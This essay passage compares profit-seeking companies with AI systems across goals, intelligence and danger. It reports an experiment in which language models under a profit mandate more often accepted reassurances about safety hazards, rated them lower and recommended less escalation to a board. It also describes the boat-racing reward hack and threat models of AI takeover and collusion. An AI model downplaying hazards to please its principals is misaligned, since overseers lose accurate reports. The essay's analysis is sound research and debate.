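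Companies also stop searching when they find something good enough, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. A bakery that wants flour for under a pound a kilo will often take the first supplier who offers it, without checking whether a more distant mill charges 97 pence. The manager has not calculated whether a longer search would save more than it cost, and probably could not, though one could still describe the choice as maximising with search costs included. Unlike a maximiser, a satisficer has no reason to keep taking over more resources once it has met its target.

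Departments want different things, too. The sales staff would like to offer twenty kinds of bread, while the bakers would rather make only one. In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March argued that companies often never resolve such conflicts. They deal with one department's target at a time and tolerate the contradictions.

This matters because of a group of mathematical results that AI researchers call coherence theorems. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, so that an agent always prefers the outcome with the higher number. When outcomes are uncertain, the agent chooses the action with the highest average number, weighted by probability. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent behaves as if it had such a function if its preferences meet four conditions. The agent must be able to compare any two options,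 and its preferences must not run in a circle. A small enough change in the probabilities of a gamble must not reverse a strict preference, and adding the same chance of a third outcome to two gambles must not change which one the agent prefers.

A board can easily break the condition against circular preferences, even if every director meets it. Suppose the bakery has money for only one of three things, and the directors rank them as follows.

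| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | oven | van | dividend |
| Director B | van | dividend | oven |
| Director C | dividend | oven | van |

Directors A and C prefer the oven to the van. A and B prefer the van to the dividend. But B and C prefer the dividend to the oven. No set of numbers can represent these majority preferences, because the oven would need a higher number than the van, the van than the dividend, and the dividend than the oven. If the board plans to pay the dividend and a consultant charges £100 for each change of plan, a majority will pay to switch to the van, then to the oven, and then back to the dividend, leaving the bakery with its original plan and £300 less.

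Real boards seldom go round in circles like this, because the chair decides the order of the votes and nobody reopens a settled question. If the board first votes between the van and the dividend, it chooses the van, and then chooses the oven over the van. If it first votes between the oven and the van, it chooses the oven, and then chooses the dividend over the oven. The company's choice is stable, but it depends on the order of the votes as much as on any goal.

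Arbital adds that the human members of a company do not satisfy the conditions either, and concludes that nobody can use the theorems to show that a company maximises one consistent thing. This is right, but it distinguishes companies from dangerous machines less than it may seem to. The theorems do not require a narrow utility function, so an agent that weighed profit against its workers' health with perfect consistency would satisfy the conditions. An incoherent company can also still do a great deal of harm.

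Arbital grants that some companies have acted psychopathically towards the outside world, but observes that even a tobacco company consists of people who would object to being turned into paperclips themselves. The third premise is therefore close to true for some companies and some victims, but false if it means that a company would sacrifice its own directors, staff, customers and shareholders to increase its profits.

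Chiang has a reply to part of this. He accepts that the people in charge are capable of insight, by which he means stepping back and asking whether what they are doing is a good idea. But he argues that capitalism does not reward them for this, and trains them to replace their own idea of what is good with whatever the market decides. Rosenthal (2021), in *The Looming Fossil Fuel Crash*, states the point more strongly, writing that famous chief executives only seem to be in charge, while the logic of profit growth tightly constrains their decisions. As evidence for his own view, Chiang noted in 2017 that many small app developers offered a paid version without advertisements, and argued that Facebook did not because it did not want to. Facebook's parent company began selling an ad-free subscription in Europe in 2023 under pressure from regulators, which fits his explanation.

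### Where the goal comes from

Stross and Chiang can therefore accept that managers are lazy, frightened and divided, and still say that something pushes companies back towards profit. The comparison with AI depends heavily on what that something is, because an agent can acquire a goal in several ways.

People can write down a goal for a company or a machine. The bakery's board resolves to raise profits by a tenth, and Bostrom's imaginary engineers tell their machine to make paperclips. The written goal may leave out something these people cared about, as in the story of the monkey's paw, which Wiener retells. But a board can pass a new resolution if it notices the omission in time.

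Market competition can make companies seem to pursue profit even when nobody chose that goal. Suppose a hundred bakeries open, some run by greedy people and some by people who love bread, and those that lose money close. After twenty years, the survivors will look as if they had been pursuing profit, including any whose owners never thought about it. Kuipers makes this argument about companies' wealth as well as their survival, and it explains why replacing a chief executive often changes so little. But the economist Armen Alchian pointed out in 1950 that a firm needs a positive profit to survive, not the largest possible one. Where competition is weak, owners have more freedom to pursue other goals. Ford had a monopoly, and Craigslist was the most widely used site of its kind in the United States, which is partly why their owners had so much profit to give up and to dispute in court.

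Stross reports that a typical company in the S&P 500 index lasted 60 years in the 1950s but under 20 by 2017, largely because companies buy one another. This is weak evidence that the market eliminates companies that neglect profit, since the shareholders of a successful small firm may also be delighted when a larger one buys it.

To train a model, developers choose a way of scoring its outputs, and a program repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The model ends up with habits that scored well, which may not include a desire for a high score. One reader of Slate Star Codex compared this to evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants but produced people who mostly do not care about having as many as possible. A company under market selection could similarly have profitable habits without anyone in it caring much about profit.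 But market pressure continues for as long as the company trades, while a model usually keeps the numbers it had at release. If the model has acquired a bad goal, its developers have to retrain it or stop using it.

### Why a language model is a poor paperclip maximiser

The fourth premise also needs testing, because the machine that people feared in 2017 was not much like the ones companies now use. Developers reward a language model for many things at once rather than giving it a single objective. Its immediate task comes from a user, who can replace that task in the next message. If someone asks for a poster advertising rye bread, the model normally makes one and stops. It has also learned something from human writing about what people don't want done in carrying out their requests, such as harming the neighbours to get more customers.

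None of this guarantees good behaviour, and the older picture fits some systems much better. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a program on a boat-racing video game that gave points for hitting targets. The program found a lagoon where the targets reappeared and circled there, crashing and catching fire, without finishing the race. It scored higher than human players. Developers use similar rewards to train language models to solve mathematical and programming problems, so a model that has learned broadly from human writing can also have some very narrow habits.

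The most direct way to compare such a model with a profit-seeking company is to use it in one and tell it to maximise profit.

### An experiment with a profit mandate

Eric So of MIT's business school did this in *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026). He invented Meridian, a household cleaning products company with annual revenue of $85 million, and had language models act as its "AI Financial Operations Assistant", reporting to the finance chief and the board. In each trial the model read one document about a possible safety problem, rated its severity and recommended whether to tell the board.

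In each of three documents, an expert employee played down a problem. In one, workplace injuries had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, and the safety coordinator noted that this was still below the five that required a report to the board. In another, the third shift worked a fifth of the hours but had seven of the twelve near-accidents. The manager attributed this to good reporting, though the shift also had many new staff and one supervisor for every nineteen workers. The last concerned a bathroom cleaning product whose eye-irritation score was exactly on a regulatory boundary using the mean and below it using the median.

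One version of the prompt stated no objective. A second gave the model the primary objective to "maximize Meridian's profitability" and an instruction to avoid both needless alarms and missed risks. A third also listed the costs of each mistake. None included an instruction to ignore safety. The study ran every combination fifty times on each of eight models from different companies, including OpenAI's o4-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, for 3,600 trials in all. A panel of three language models, one of which was also being tested, judged whether each answer accepted the reassuring explanation.

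With the plain profit mandate, models accepted the reassurance 6.8 percentage points more often. They recommended telling the board in 60.5% of trials, compared with 74.4% without a mandate and 66.0% when the prompt listed the costs on both sides. The models acknowledged the risk in their written reasoning in more than 99% of cases. Without a mandate, they used profitability as a reason to escalate in 56.0% of their reasoning records, for example because lawsuits cost more than investigations. With the mandate, this fell to 46.1%, while the share using profitability to dismiss the concern rose from 24.2% to 36.1%.

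The shift towards reassurance varied widely around the average. It was over 15 points for o4-mini and Grok 3 Mini, and close to zero for the Qwen, Gemini and Claude models. In a small follow-up, o4-mini's shift fell from about 20 points to 3 when it reasoned for longer.

On four of the models, So also tried different objectives after removing the warning against needless alarms. The table shows how much more or less often they accepted the reassurance than models with no stated objective.

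| Objective | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Maximise efficiency | +9.7 |
| Maximise growth | +9.7 |
| Maximise profit | +8.3 |
| Sound business judgment | +7.2 |
| Profit plus safety | +6.4 |
| Aligned with stakeholders | +6.4 |
| Reasonable diligence | +6.1 |
| Safety only | +0.6 |

He concludes that the direction of the objective causes the shift, and that this is a failure of alignment rather than mere obedience, since obedient models would have become more cautious when told to pursue safety. But the models may already have been fairly cautious by default, which would have left them less room to become more so. Oddly, "reasonable diligence" and concern for stakeholders had almost as much effect as profit, though the evidence for those two effects is weaker and they could be due to chance. Perhaps any language that prompts a model to reason like a manager makes it more likely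 to accept a colleague's reassurance.

It is also hard to call the result a failure because So deliberately chose borderline cases, and a sensible manager might not trouble the board about four injuries when the rule sets the threshold at five. When the danger was obvious, such as an immediate fire hazard, every model escalated it whatever its instructions. The models also date from 2025, and each saw only a single document, with no colleagues to consult and no history at the company.

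The experiment still informs the comparison, mainly through its severity ratings. After reading the same document, the models sometimes rated a problem's severity as low under a profit mandate, but almost never did so without a mandate. A perfect profit maximiser would have no reason to misjudge a hazard, since it would need an accurate estimate to find the cheapest response. It might misreport the hazard to influence the board, and So admits that some models may have taken "severity" to mean the effect on the business. But the models behaved more like employees who know what their boss wants to hear than like paperclip maximisers. The pattern resembles motivated reasoning, in which people find grounds for the conclusion they want while believing themselves objective.

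### Does the likeness make companies the real danger?

In his reply to Chiang on Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander accepted much of Chiang's description. He counts companies and future superintelligences as non-human optimisers, along with evolution, which optimises for reproduction, and politics, which optimises for getting elected. All of them can neglect what people value, and ignorance need not be the cause. The people at Facebook know that friends enjoy meeting in person, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge.

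Alexander objects to the final step. Two optimisers may be dangerous for similar reasons, but the danger of one is no evidence that the other is safe. He made the same point with his parody about stars and fusion power. He also rejects Chiang's claim that technology billionaires have projected their own ruthlessness onto machines and created "a devil in their own image". The theory came from Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who Alexander thinks was living in Chicago at the time, and Silicon Valley took it up later. Alexander compares Chiang's argument to dismissing global warming because film stars worry about it and Hollywood has behaved badly.

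Several of Alexander's readers thought he had missed the point, because Chiang was writing about capitalism and used AI only to illuminate it. That reading fits most of the essay. It also fits Chiang's later view that "most fears about A.I. are best understood as fears about capitalism", from a 2021 interview quoted in The New York Times' *The Imminent Danger of A.I. Is One We’re Not Talking About*. But Chiang also argues directly against the fear of superintelligence. He says that superintelligence is so poorly defined that we could just as well imagine a kindly genie, or a mathematician who spends all its time on theorems nobody else can understand. One reader answered that if superintelligence could take any of a billion forms, we have no reason to think most of them are safe. Another replied that even the mathematician might want the atoms in our bodies to build a bigger brain.

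Another reader connected the two worries in a way that neither Chiang nor Alexander had. The reader argued that the organisations most likely to build a very powerful AI are companies seeking profit, and that they may pass that goal on to what they build. This could happen even if neither the company nor the machine is a maximiser. For example, some of the models gave fewer safety warnings even though nobody at the fictional Meridian had asked for that.

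## Intelligence: in what sense is a company smarter than a person?

If companies pass their goals on to the AI they build, the consequences will depend on how much more the AI can do than the company. People who call companies superintelligent usually point to products such as an airliner, which Boeing can design and no single engineer could. But designing an airliner suits a large organisation, and companies do much less well at other kinds of work.

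### Bostrom's three kinds

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguishes three ways in which a system could far exceed the human mind:

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance, across many very general fields, "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system".
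- A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and thinks much better, so that it can do things people in practice cannot do at all. Bostrom compares the gap to the one between humans and other animals.

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to this part of the book, draws a comparison with a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones. It also suggests that "collective" is the odd one out, since working as a group is a means of getting faster or better results.

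Companies come closest to collective superintelligence. AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles on AI safety, gives the examples of companies designing every part of a smartphone and selling coffee in thousands of places at once. But companies lack speed superintelligence, because no number of employees could write an operating system in one minute. The site also argues that they lack quality superintelligence, based on the plausible guess that ten thousand average physicists working together would probably not have matched Einstein's discovery of general relativity.

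Bostrom defines a collective superintelligence as a system of many smaller intellects that vastly outperforms any current cognitive system. Existing companies are among those current systems, so none of them qualifies. He thinks that each of the three kinds of superintelligence (speed, collective and quality) could eventually build the other two. Similarly, a company cannot think quickly but can pay engineers to build a system that does.

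### Work that divides and work that does not

A rocket company can give the engine to one engineer, the aerodynamics to another and the electronics to a third. Nobody could be expert in all of these, so the company has broader expertise than any one person could have. But each part of the rocket is still only as good as the people working on it can make it.

Some tasks cannot be divided effectively among many people. Arbital gives the example of a company the size of Microsoft trying to win at the board game Go in 2010, before computers could beat professionals. The company could choose the strongest player on its staff, but it would not play far above that person's level and would lose to the world champion. Similarly, in the computer strategy game StarCraft, a team of fairly good players sharing control of one army would plausibly lose to a single excellent player. StarCraft used to serve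 as an example on the grounds that people still beat machines at it, but that argument has been out of date since DeepMind's program AlphaStar reached the game's top league in 2019.

According to Arbital, corporate strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design, and companies are usually worse at it than their cleverest employee. If so, a company with a superhuman ability to make aircraft can still be no better than a person at deciding which aircraft to make.

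*Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity*, a post on LessWrong, argues that an organisation's intelligence should be judged only by the skills relevant to its goals. The AI safety researcher Luke Muehlhauser had told the post's writer that organisations are not superintelligent because they are not better than people at everything people do, such as composing music or proving theorems. The writer replies that an oil company has no need to compose music. By the post's standard, however, even a pocket calculator would count as highly intelligent. Predicting what a system might do also requires knowing how it would cope with a problem outside its usual business.

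The post makes a better point in reply to Muehlhauser's claim that the brains in an organisation can be no bigger than skulls allow. Many organisations, the writer says, also think with warehouses full of computers. A comparison between companies and AI is clearest if it leaves out the AI that companies use, but leaving it out misdescribes more and more companies.

### Kasparov against the World

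In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then widely regarded as the world's best chess player, played a single game over the internet against a "World Team" that anybody could join. The team had a day to choose each move by vote. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part, and Kasparov won after 62 moves. Arbital cites the game as evidence that a crowd is little better than its strongest members at this kind of task.

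Michael Nielsen draws almost the opposite lesson in his essay *Kasparov versus the World*. Kasparov said he had put more effort into this game than into any other, and that he gained a decisive advantage only after move 51. He could also read much of his opponents' discussion, which was public. Nielsen concludes that the team played far better than anyone would have expected from its individual members.

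He gives much of the credit to Irina Krush, a fifteen-year-old who was one of the team's four official advisers. While most of the experts ignored the public forum, Krush collected its best ideas, corresponded with grandmasters and published a tree of possible moves with the strongest arguments for and against each. Voters no longer had to repeat analysis others had already done. The World played her recommendation on every move from 10 to 50.

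Two readers commenting on the essay had voted in the game, and one thought Kasparov had really been playing Krush's small group, with everyone else following along. Another reader, a strong chess player, pointed out that allowing a day per move took away much of Kasparov's advantage. He was famous for calculating in his head, but his opponents could move pieces around on a board and look up openings in books. This reader would have bet on three ordinary grandmasters analysing together to beat Kasparov at that pace.

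Most of the 50,000 contributed little, so the game is weak evidence about the value of numbers and better evidence about the value of organisation. Three years earlier, another former champion, Anatoly Karpov, had easily beaten an online crowd that had no comparable way of coordinating. The 1999 team had someone to sort its ideas, and it came close to the best individual player in the world but did not surpass him. A 2010 study fits this reading. According to AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence*, it found that a group's performance across varied tasks depended more on how well its members coordinated than on how intelligent they were.

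### The best of a thousand ideas

A group can also have everyone work on the whole problem and keep the best answer. A simple model shows how much this helps. Suppose that each person's idea gets a score, and that scores follow a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve) with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. About two-thirds of ideas then score between 80 and 120. If *n* people each have one idea, independently, and the group always keeps the best, the average score of the idea it keeps is

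100 + 20*e*

where *e* is the average of the highest of *n* draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For two people *e* is 0.564, so the average rises to about 111. For a hundred people it is 2.508, which gives about 150, and for a thousand it is 3.241, which gives about 165.

A popular video about this model gives lower averages: 107 for two people, about 125 for a hundred and about 135 for a thousand. These averages imply a standard deviation between 10 and 13, not the 20 stated in the video.

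A thousand people do far better than one person working alone, who would have an idea as good as 165 only about once in 1,700 attempts. But the returns diminish quickly. Going from one person to a hundred adds 50 points, and hiring another nine hundred adds only 15. The entire population of the world, about eight billion people, would reach roughly 228. Even that may be too high, because a bell curve has no upper limit, whereas there may be ideas that no human would ever have.

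The model also assumes that people's ideas are independent, and colleagues who read the same reports and went to the same universities will tend to make the same mistakes. Let *r* be the correlation between any two people's scores. One can then think of each score as having a shared part, which is the same for everybody, and an individual part. Choosing the best idea gains nothing from the shared part. The individual part has a standard deviation of 20 times the square root of (1 − *r*), so the gain from choosing shrinks by that square root:

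100 + 20*e* × √(1 − *r*)

| People | Independent ideas (*r* = 0) | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 111 | 108 | 104 |
| 100 | 150 | 135 | 116 |
| 1,000 | 165 | 146 | 120 |

With a correlation of 0.5, a thousand people do a little worse than a hundred independent people. At 0.9, they do worse than ten independent people, who would average about 131.

This matters for AI because developers in 2026 can set hundreds of agents to work on one task, and the agents are often copies of a single model. Copies give different answers to the same question mainly because the program chooses words partly at random, so their answers may be much more correlated than those of human colleagues. If so, a thousand copies would be a poor substitute for a thousand people with different educations. Developers can lower the correlation by giving the agents different instructions or sources, or by mixing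 models from several companies.

But by the same formula, AI could also outperform a company by having better ideas on average. If a model's average idea scored 150, a single copy would match the hundred independent people. The model's average matters more than the number of copies, and a company has much less control over how well people think on average.

### Recognising a good idea

The calculation assumes that the group can always tell which idea is best. Sometimes it can, because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Anyone can test whether a key opens a lock. Other answers are hard to judge without the skill needed to produce them. A bystander can see that a rocket design was bad after the rocket explodes, but only someone who could nearly have designed a better one can see it in the blueprints.

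Groups have an advantage in catching errors. AI Impacts describes a 1932 experiment in which Shaw compared individuals with groups of four on reasoning problems and word puzzles. The groups solved the problems more often. Even when no group found the answer, most of the suggestions that groups rejected were wrong, and the person who rejected a suggestion was usually not the one who had made it. Copies of one AI model may be worse at this, because a mistake that convinces one copy is likely to convince the copy checking its work.

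In a company, a few people at the top usually make the final check. If an employee has a brilliant idea that the directors cannot recognise as brilliant, the company will not act on it. The standard illustration is a move that DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played in its March 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. One commentator took the move, the 37th of the second game, for a mistake, but it turned out to be central to AlphaGo's victory. A company playing Go by committee would almost certainly have rejected it, even if someone had suggested it.

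Google estimated the chance of a human playing move 37 at 1 in 10,000, and gave the same odds for Lee's move 78, which won him the fourth game. Humans can therefore find moves this strange, and move 37 was not beyond human understanding. But Lee did not need anyone's approval to play move 78. The two moves suggest that a committee can be less inventive than both a machine and one of its own members.

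A company could avoid this limit by doing whatever a sufficiently good machine recommends. Its directors would then be acting on advice they could not check, like an amateur copying moves from a chess program.

That amateur also illustrates what Arbital calls instrumental efficiency. A system is instrumentally efficient relative to you if you can never find a better way to its goal than the one it chose. When a modern chess program makes a move that looks like a blunder, an ordinary player should conclude that they have misunderstood the position. People don't have to defer to companies in this way. One reader of the AI Impacts article comments that a company's share price often jumps when it dismisses its chief executive or abandons a policy that many outsiders had long known to be a mistake, and concludes that companies are not superintelligences. Another commenter replies that efficiency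 is relative, and that people might still learn from cases in which someone had to constrain an institution that would become more capable than they were.

### Throughput and latency

A hundred bakers can make a hundred times as many loaves as one, but they cannot make one loaf in a hundredth of the time, because the dough still has to rise. Engineers would say that extra bakers increase throughput, the amount of work a system completes in a given time, without reducing latency, the time it takes to complete one piece of work. A disk full of data sent by post has high throughput but also high latency. An old dial-up connection delivers its first bit almost at once, but may need weeks to deliver as much as the disk holds.

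Like a disk sent by post, which holds a lot of data but arrives slowly, a company can get through an enormous amount of work but is slow to make any one decision. A decision that depends on people takes at least as long as those people need to think, and usually longer because they have to arrange a meeting. Arbital's explanation is that speed "does not parallelize".

*Superintelligence 5* describes an apparent exception. If someone steals chewing gum from a branch of the American retailer Target, an employee may stop them in seconds. But this is only as fast as one person guarding their own gum, and the organisation did its thinking months or years earlier, when managers decided where to put staff and what to tell them. High-frequency trading firms use programs that buy and sell faster than any person could follow, but these firms too react quickly only to situations that their programmers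 prepared for.

A general AI system might have both high throughput and low latency, and so could think afresh about an unexpected problem faster than a person. Bostrom's argument for this starts from the fact that electronic components can run about ten million times faster than neurons. A machine would not necessarily think faster by the same factor, because a language model may need many billions of calculations to produce one word. Still, current models read and write much faster than people do.

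How much this speeds up a whole project depends on what else the project needs. Suppose a new cleaning product takes a hundred days to develop: ninety days of thinking and writing, and ten days of waiting for a safety test. A machine that did the thinking and writing instantly would still have to wait ten days for the test, so the project could go at most ten times faster. Slow governments can sometimes keep up with companies because companies are slow too. They could rely on AI being slow only where its work includes steps that nobody can speed up, such as tests, building work or waiting for a human to reply.

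### What software could do that a company cannot

Speed is one of several advantages that a paperclip maximiser could have over a company, according to Arbital. Most of the others exist because a company's intelligence comes from people, whose minds it cannot copy, enlarge or redesign.

An organisation that can copy its AIs doesn't have to train each new worker. The bakery's best baker may need three years to train an apprentice, who may then leave for a competitor. A developer with enough computers can immediately start another copy of a trained AI, with everything the original had learned. Arbital also expects the copies to cooperate perfectly, which employees never do. This is less certain for today's agents, because two copies of a model may follow conflicting instructions from different users.

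A company that needs more intelligence for one hard problem has to hire more people, who can share their thoughts only by talking and writing. Arbital points out that a machine could instead be one much larger brain, whose parts exchange information far faster. This might be decisive for problems that someone has to hold in mind all at once, which is perhaps why the ten thousand average physicists would not have found general relativity. But this advantage comes from making a single model bigger, and a team of AI agents does not automatically have it. The agents commonly send one another written messages, as office workers do, and can lose important details in the same way.

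The largest difference between a company and an AI may be in self-improvement. A company can recruit better staff or reorganise its departments, but it can't alter how its employees' brains work. Arbital says that attempts to improve a company's thinking tend to end in bureaucracy. It adds that very few companies have even set up internal prediction markets, in which staff bet on questions such as whether a product will be ready on time, perhaps because the results would embarrass overconfident managers. An AI that could improve its own algorithms might use the improved version to find further improvements, and so on, in a process known as an intelligence explosion.

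Whether it would happen depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find. In an informal count, one reader of *Superintelligence 5* compared four lists of significant advances in science and technology and estimated that the number per scientist fell by a factor of between 1,000 and 10,000 from 1800 to 2000. The reader blamed the way science is organised, arguing that scientists cannot keep up with everything their colleagues publish. A physicist replied that the easy discoveries had already been made. In his field, graphene (a sheet of carbon one atom thick), the first researchers won a Nobel Prize for attaching a few wires to a sheet and measuring it. About eight years later, a publishable experiment required stacking several perfectly clean layers without letting them touch in the wrong places.

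The two explanations have different implications for AI. If the problem is that scientists cannot absorb one another's work, then software that reads quickly and shares its memories could avoid much of that problem. If the easy discoveries have already been made, the remaining ones will be hard for a machine too, though it may make them faster than people would. Falling returns do not rule out rapid progress, since science transformed the world during the same two centuries.

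So far, the system that improves itself has been a company together with its software, rather than a machine on its own. In 2026, models write much of the code that AI developers use to build the next models, and they do some of the research, while people choose the questions and often have to intervene in longer tasks. The LessWrong post's case for counting an organisation's computers therefore looks stronger than it did when the post appeared, because an AI developer can now upgrade part of its own thinking, which Arbital said companies could not do.

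Speed and self-improvement together could also give one developer a lead that no ordinary company has had. Arbital imagines two AI projects, one of them two months behind the other, which would be a small gap between companies. But if the leading project's AI could do its own research a hundred times faster than people, it would fit nearly seventeen years of thinking into those two months. Tests and experiments that take a fixed time would reduce the lead, perhaps greatly. Companies have always had competitors and governments that think as fast as they do, which is one reason Arbital doubts that their record shows how dangerous a superintelligence would be.

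## Danger: does the record of companies show that AI will be safe?

Large companies can do things no single person can, and humanity has survived centuries of them. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) used this fact against the usual argument that advanced AI would be disastrous. She said the same reasoning implies that companies will destroy the world, and since few people believe that, the reasoning must be missing something. She did not say that companies prove AI safe.

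### The same argument about companies

The "x-risk" in the title is existential risk, the risk that humanity will die out or permanently lose most of its potential. Grace first sets out the standard argument that superhuman AI poses such a risk. By "superhuman" she means somewhat more capable than the most capable human, a much lower threshold than Bostrom's superintelligence.

1. Any given superhuman AI system is likely to have goals. Businesses will pay for systems that pursue goals, and training may produce goals that nobody intended. The coherence theorems may also give a system with some goals a reason to pursue them more consistently.
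2. Those goals will probably be so bad that, by human standards, achieving them would leave the future about as worthless as an empty universe. Nobody knows how to specify human values, and most other goals give a system reasons to take control of everything. A destructive goal can also be useful for a while. An AI told only to maximise a company's revenue might earn a lot of money before it became powerful enough to do so at society's expense. Even if developers found a good goal, they would not know how to make training instil it.
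3. If most of these systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because the systems will get their way. They might do so quickly, through new technology or self-improvement, or slowly, by using their greater intelligence to accumulate money and power.

Grace then replaces "AI system" with "corporation" in the argument. In this version, companies have goals because goals are profitable, and nobody knows how to give them exactly the goals people want. Companies are also more capable than any individual, so power and resources can be expected to flow to them until they control the future. She admits that a few details, such as machine learning, do not carry over, but she does not think the argument depends on them.

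The new version describes real problems with companies, but hardly anyone expects them to end humanity. Philosophers say that such an argument proves too much. Either one of its steps is weak for both companies and AI, or the two differ in a way that the standard case leaves out. Grace suggests that companies might be safer because they consist of humans, or because they are not clever or coherent enough. Arbital adds that companies face rivals of equal strength, and that their staff do not want to die. A difference can rescue the standard case only if it explains why companies have not destroyed us and if AI lacks whatever protected us.

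### Capability

Two AI safety researchers who replied to Grace argued mainly about capability. They thought it matters little whether a system is somewhat cleverer than one person, because developers will keep building stronger systems until some could overpower everybody. They argued that people want difficult things done, and that competition makes those things more difficult. For example, an AI that places advertisements well might win an election for the Democrats, but once the Republicans have one too, winning takes a stronger AI.

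Companies cannot keep growing stronger by hiring more people. A company with two million workers employs about one in four thousand of the world's people, and those workers only partly share its aims. Hiring more also makes the company harder to coordinate.

This is a real difference, but it makes the standard case depend on how much stronger AI becomes, and how quickly. Grace argues that humans owe their power much more to the knowledge and tools that societies accumulate than to individual intelligence. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took a hundred thousand people several years, even though John von Neumann, a famously brilliant mathematician, took part. An AI somewhat cleverer than von Neumann would also be no match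 for a whole society. But if all the world's AI systems together could do as much thinking as a million modern civilisations, they probably could take over.

One reader objected that the strength needed for a takeover keeps rising. In 1532 the Spanish began their conquest of the Inca Empire with 168 soldiers, and a modern force could probably do it with far fewer. Yet no single soldier can take over a modern country, because everyone else has better weapons too. People may likewise learn to control AI as it improves, and may use some AI systems to restrain others. One of the two researchers conceded that their reply had not answered this objection well, but expected AI to improve much faster than people's ability to manage it. If that is right, capability does distinguish AI from companies, which have never become more capable than the societies around them.

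### Coherence

Grace uses the term "pseudo-agent" for anything that pushes towards a goal without perfectly maximising it. Perfect maximisation would take more computation than any physical system can do, so people, companies and AI systems are all pseudo-agents, to different degrees. The range runs roughly from a thermostat to a system that keeps your room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit by upgrading the house, buying research and building a mining empire.

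Companies are some way from that extreme, which may be part of why they are tolerable. But customers may not want extreme AI systems either. Grace observes that employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who advance the company's success in ways nobody foresaw. An AI that behaves like someone trying to make Walmart profitable would forecast sales and plan strategy, not invent a technology for manipulating everyone's brains. If this is the kind of AI that sells, companies and AI are both incoherent to some degree, so incoherence cannot explain why only AI would be deadly.

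The two researchers answered that a system need not be a perfect maximiser to be dangerous. If it reliably achieves something that all of humanity currently cannot, it must use a method nobody else has found, and they expect most such methods to involve acquiring resources or manipulating people. This argument is more plausible for preventing all disease than for running Walmart, but it relies on a guess about what the unknown methods are like. Chess programs find winning moves that no human would, and they do nothing outside the game, though a system working in the wider world would have more opportunities to acquire resources or manipulate people.

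### Rivals

Trying to take over the world is a bad plan for a company partly because others would stop it. Grace makes a similar point about her own goals. Controlling the universe might help her find good romance, but it would take an absurd amount of effort. She also imagines superintelligent systems that try to maximise Amazon's market share while broadly obeying the law. In this scenario, people buy a huge amount from Amazon, perhaps too much, but killing everyone is never the best way to increase sales.

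Whether a takeover would be equally unattractive to an AI depends on how strong its rivals are. Arbital describes the extreme case in terms of the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players meet repeatedly and each is tempted to cheat. Each has a reason to cooperate because the other may punish cheating in a later round. That reason disappears if one player can dismantle the other and use its atoms for something else. An AI with a very large lead would be in this position, and no company ever has been.

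Many AI systems of similar strength might restrain one another as companies do, unless they colluded. Copies of one model would have much in common, which could make collusion easier. But secret cooperation is difficult, as failed military coups illustrate. Someone who breaks a promise to the government gives fellow plotters reason to doubt promises made to them. It is therefore unclear whether making AI systems more cooperative would make people safer.

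### Other precedents

Another critic of Grace thought she should have included governments, which have been the most powerful organisations in history. If the greatest danger comes from the most powerful AI systems, the natural comparison is with the most powerful human organisations. Governments have built enough nuclear weapons to cause a global catastrophe, and have apparently come close to using them several times. Some have seized great power and brought disaster on millions of people. Governments would also presumably stop any company from keeping a nuclear arsenal, so companies may have a better record partly because governments restrain them.

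The critic imagined people on another Earth, where no organisation is larger than a family, asking us whether larger ones are dangerous. It would be a mistake to tell them only about companies. A reader replied that governments exist to protect their citizens, while companies answer to their owners. But this makes the record of governments more worrying, because a better purpose did not prevent the disasters. Still, no government has ever ruled everybody or lasted forever, so the record of governments does not show that the standard case is right either.

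*Precedents for the Unprecedented* considers a much darker comparison, the British colonisation of Australia. A society with stronger technology and organisation seized the land, devastated the Aboriginal population and treated Aboriginal values as negligible. A far more capable AI might treat humanity in the same way. Arbital uses "reference class tennis" for disputes in which each side keeps returning to its favourite comparison. One way to get past such a dispute is to ask what caused each outcome. In Australia, one side was much stronger and mainly wanted the other's land. Companies have never been that much stronger than everyone else, and they have needed people as workers and customers.

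Arbital also describes the mistake of treating AI as safe because companies are familiar. It calls this "precedented therefore harmless", a version of what it calls the harmless supernova fallacy. People live safely with fires, which give off heat as a supernova does, but it does not follow that a nearby supernova would be safe. The criticism is fair when applied to those who find the record of companies reassuring in itself, but it does not apply to Grace, who tentatively concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, though she does not see how anyone could think disaster overwhelmingly likely.

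### Human members, and the harm they allow

A company that set out to kill everyone would need the help of employees, who would be among the victims. This is the best explanation for why companies have not caused extinction, but an AI that could act without human help would not face the same constraint.

Wanting to survive has not stopped companies from doing serious damage when the danger is gradual and shared. Tobacco companies spent decades using their wealth to influence government policy and public attitudes, although some of their staff and shareholders presumably smoked. The directors of oil and coal companies are themselves exposed to the warming their products cause. Kuipers points out that a company with large investments in farmland or coastal property could easily justify spending money on climate change. But a company that sells fuel gets the profit from each sale, while the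 harm is spread over everybody.

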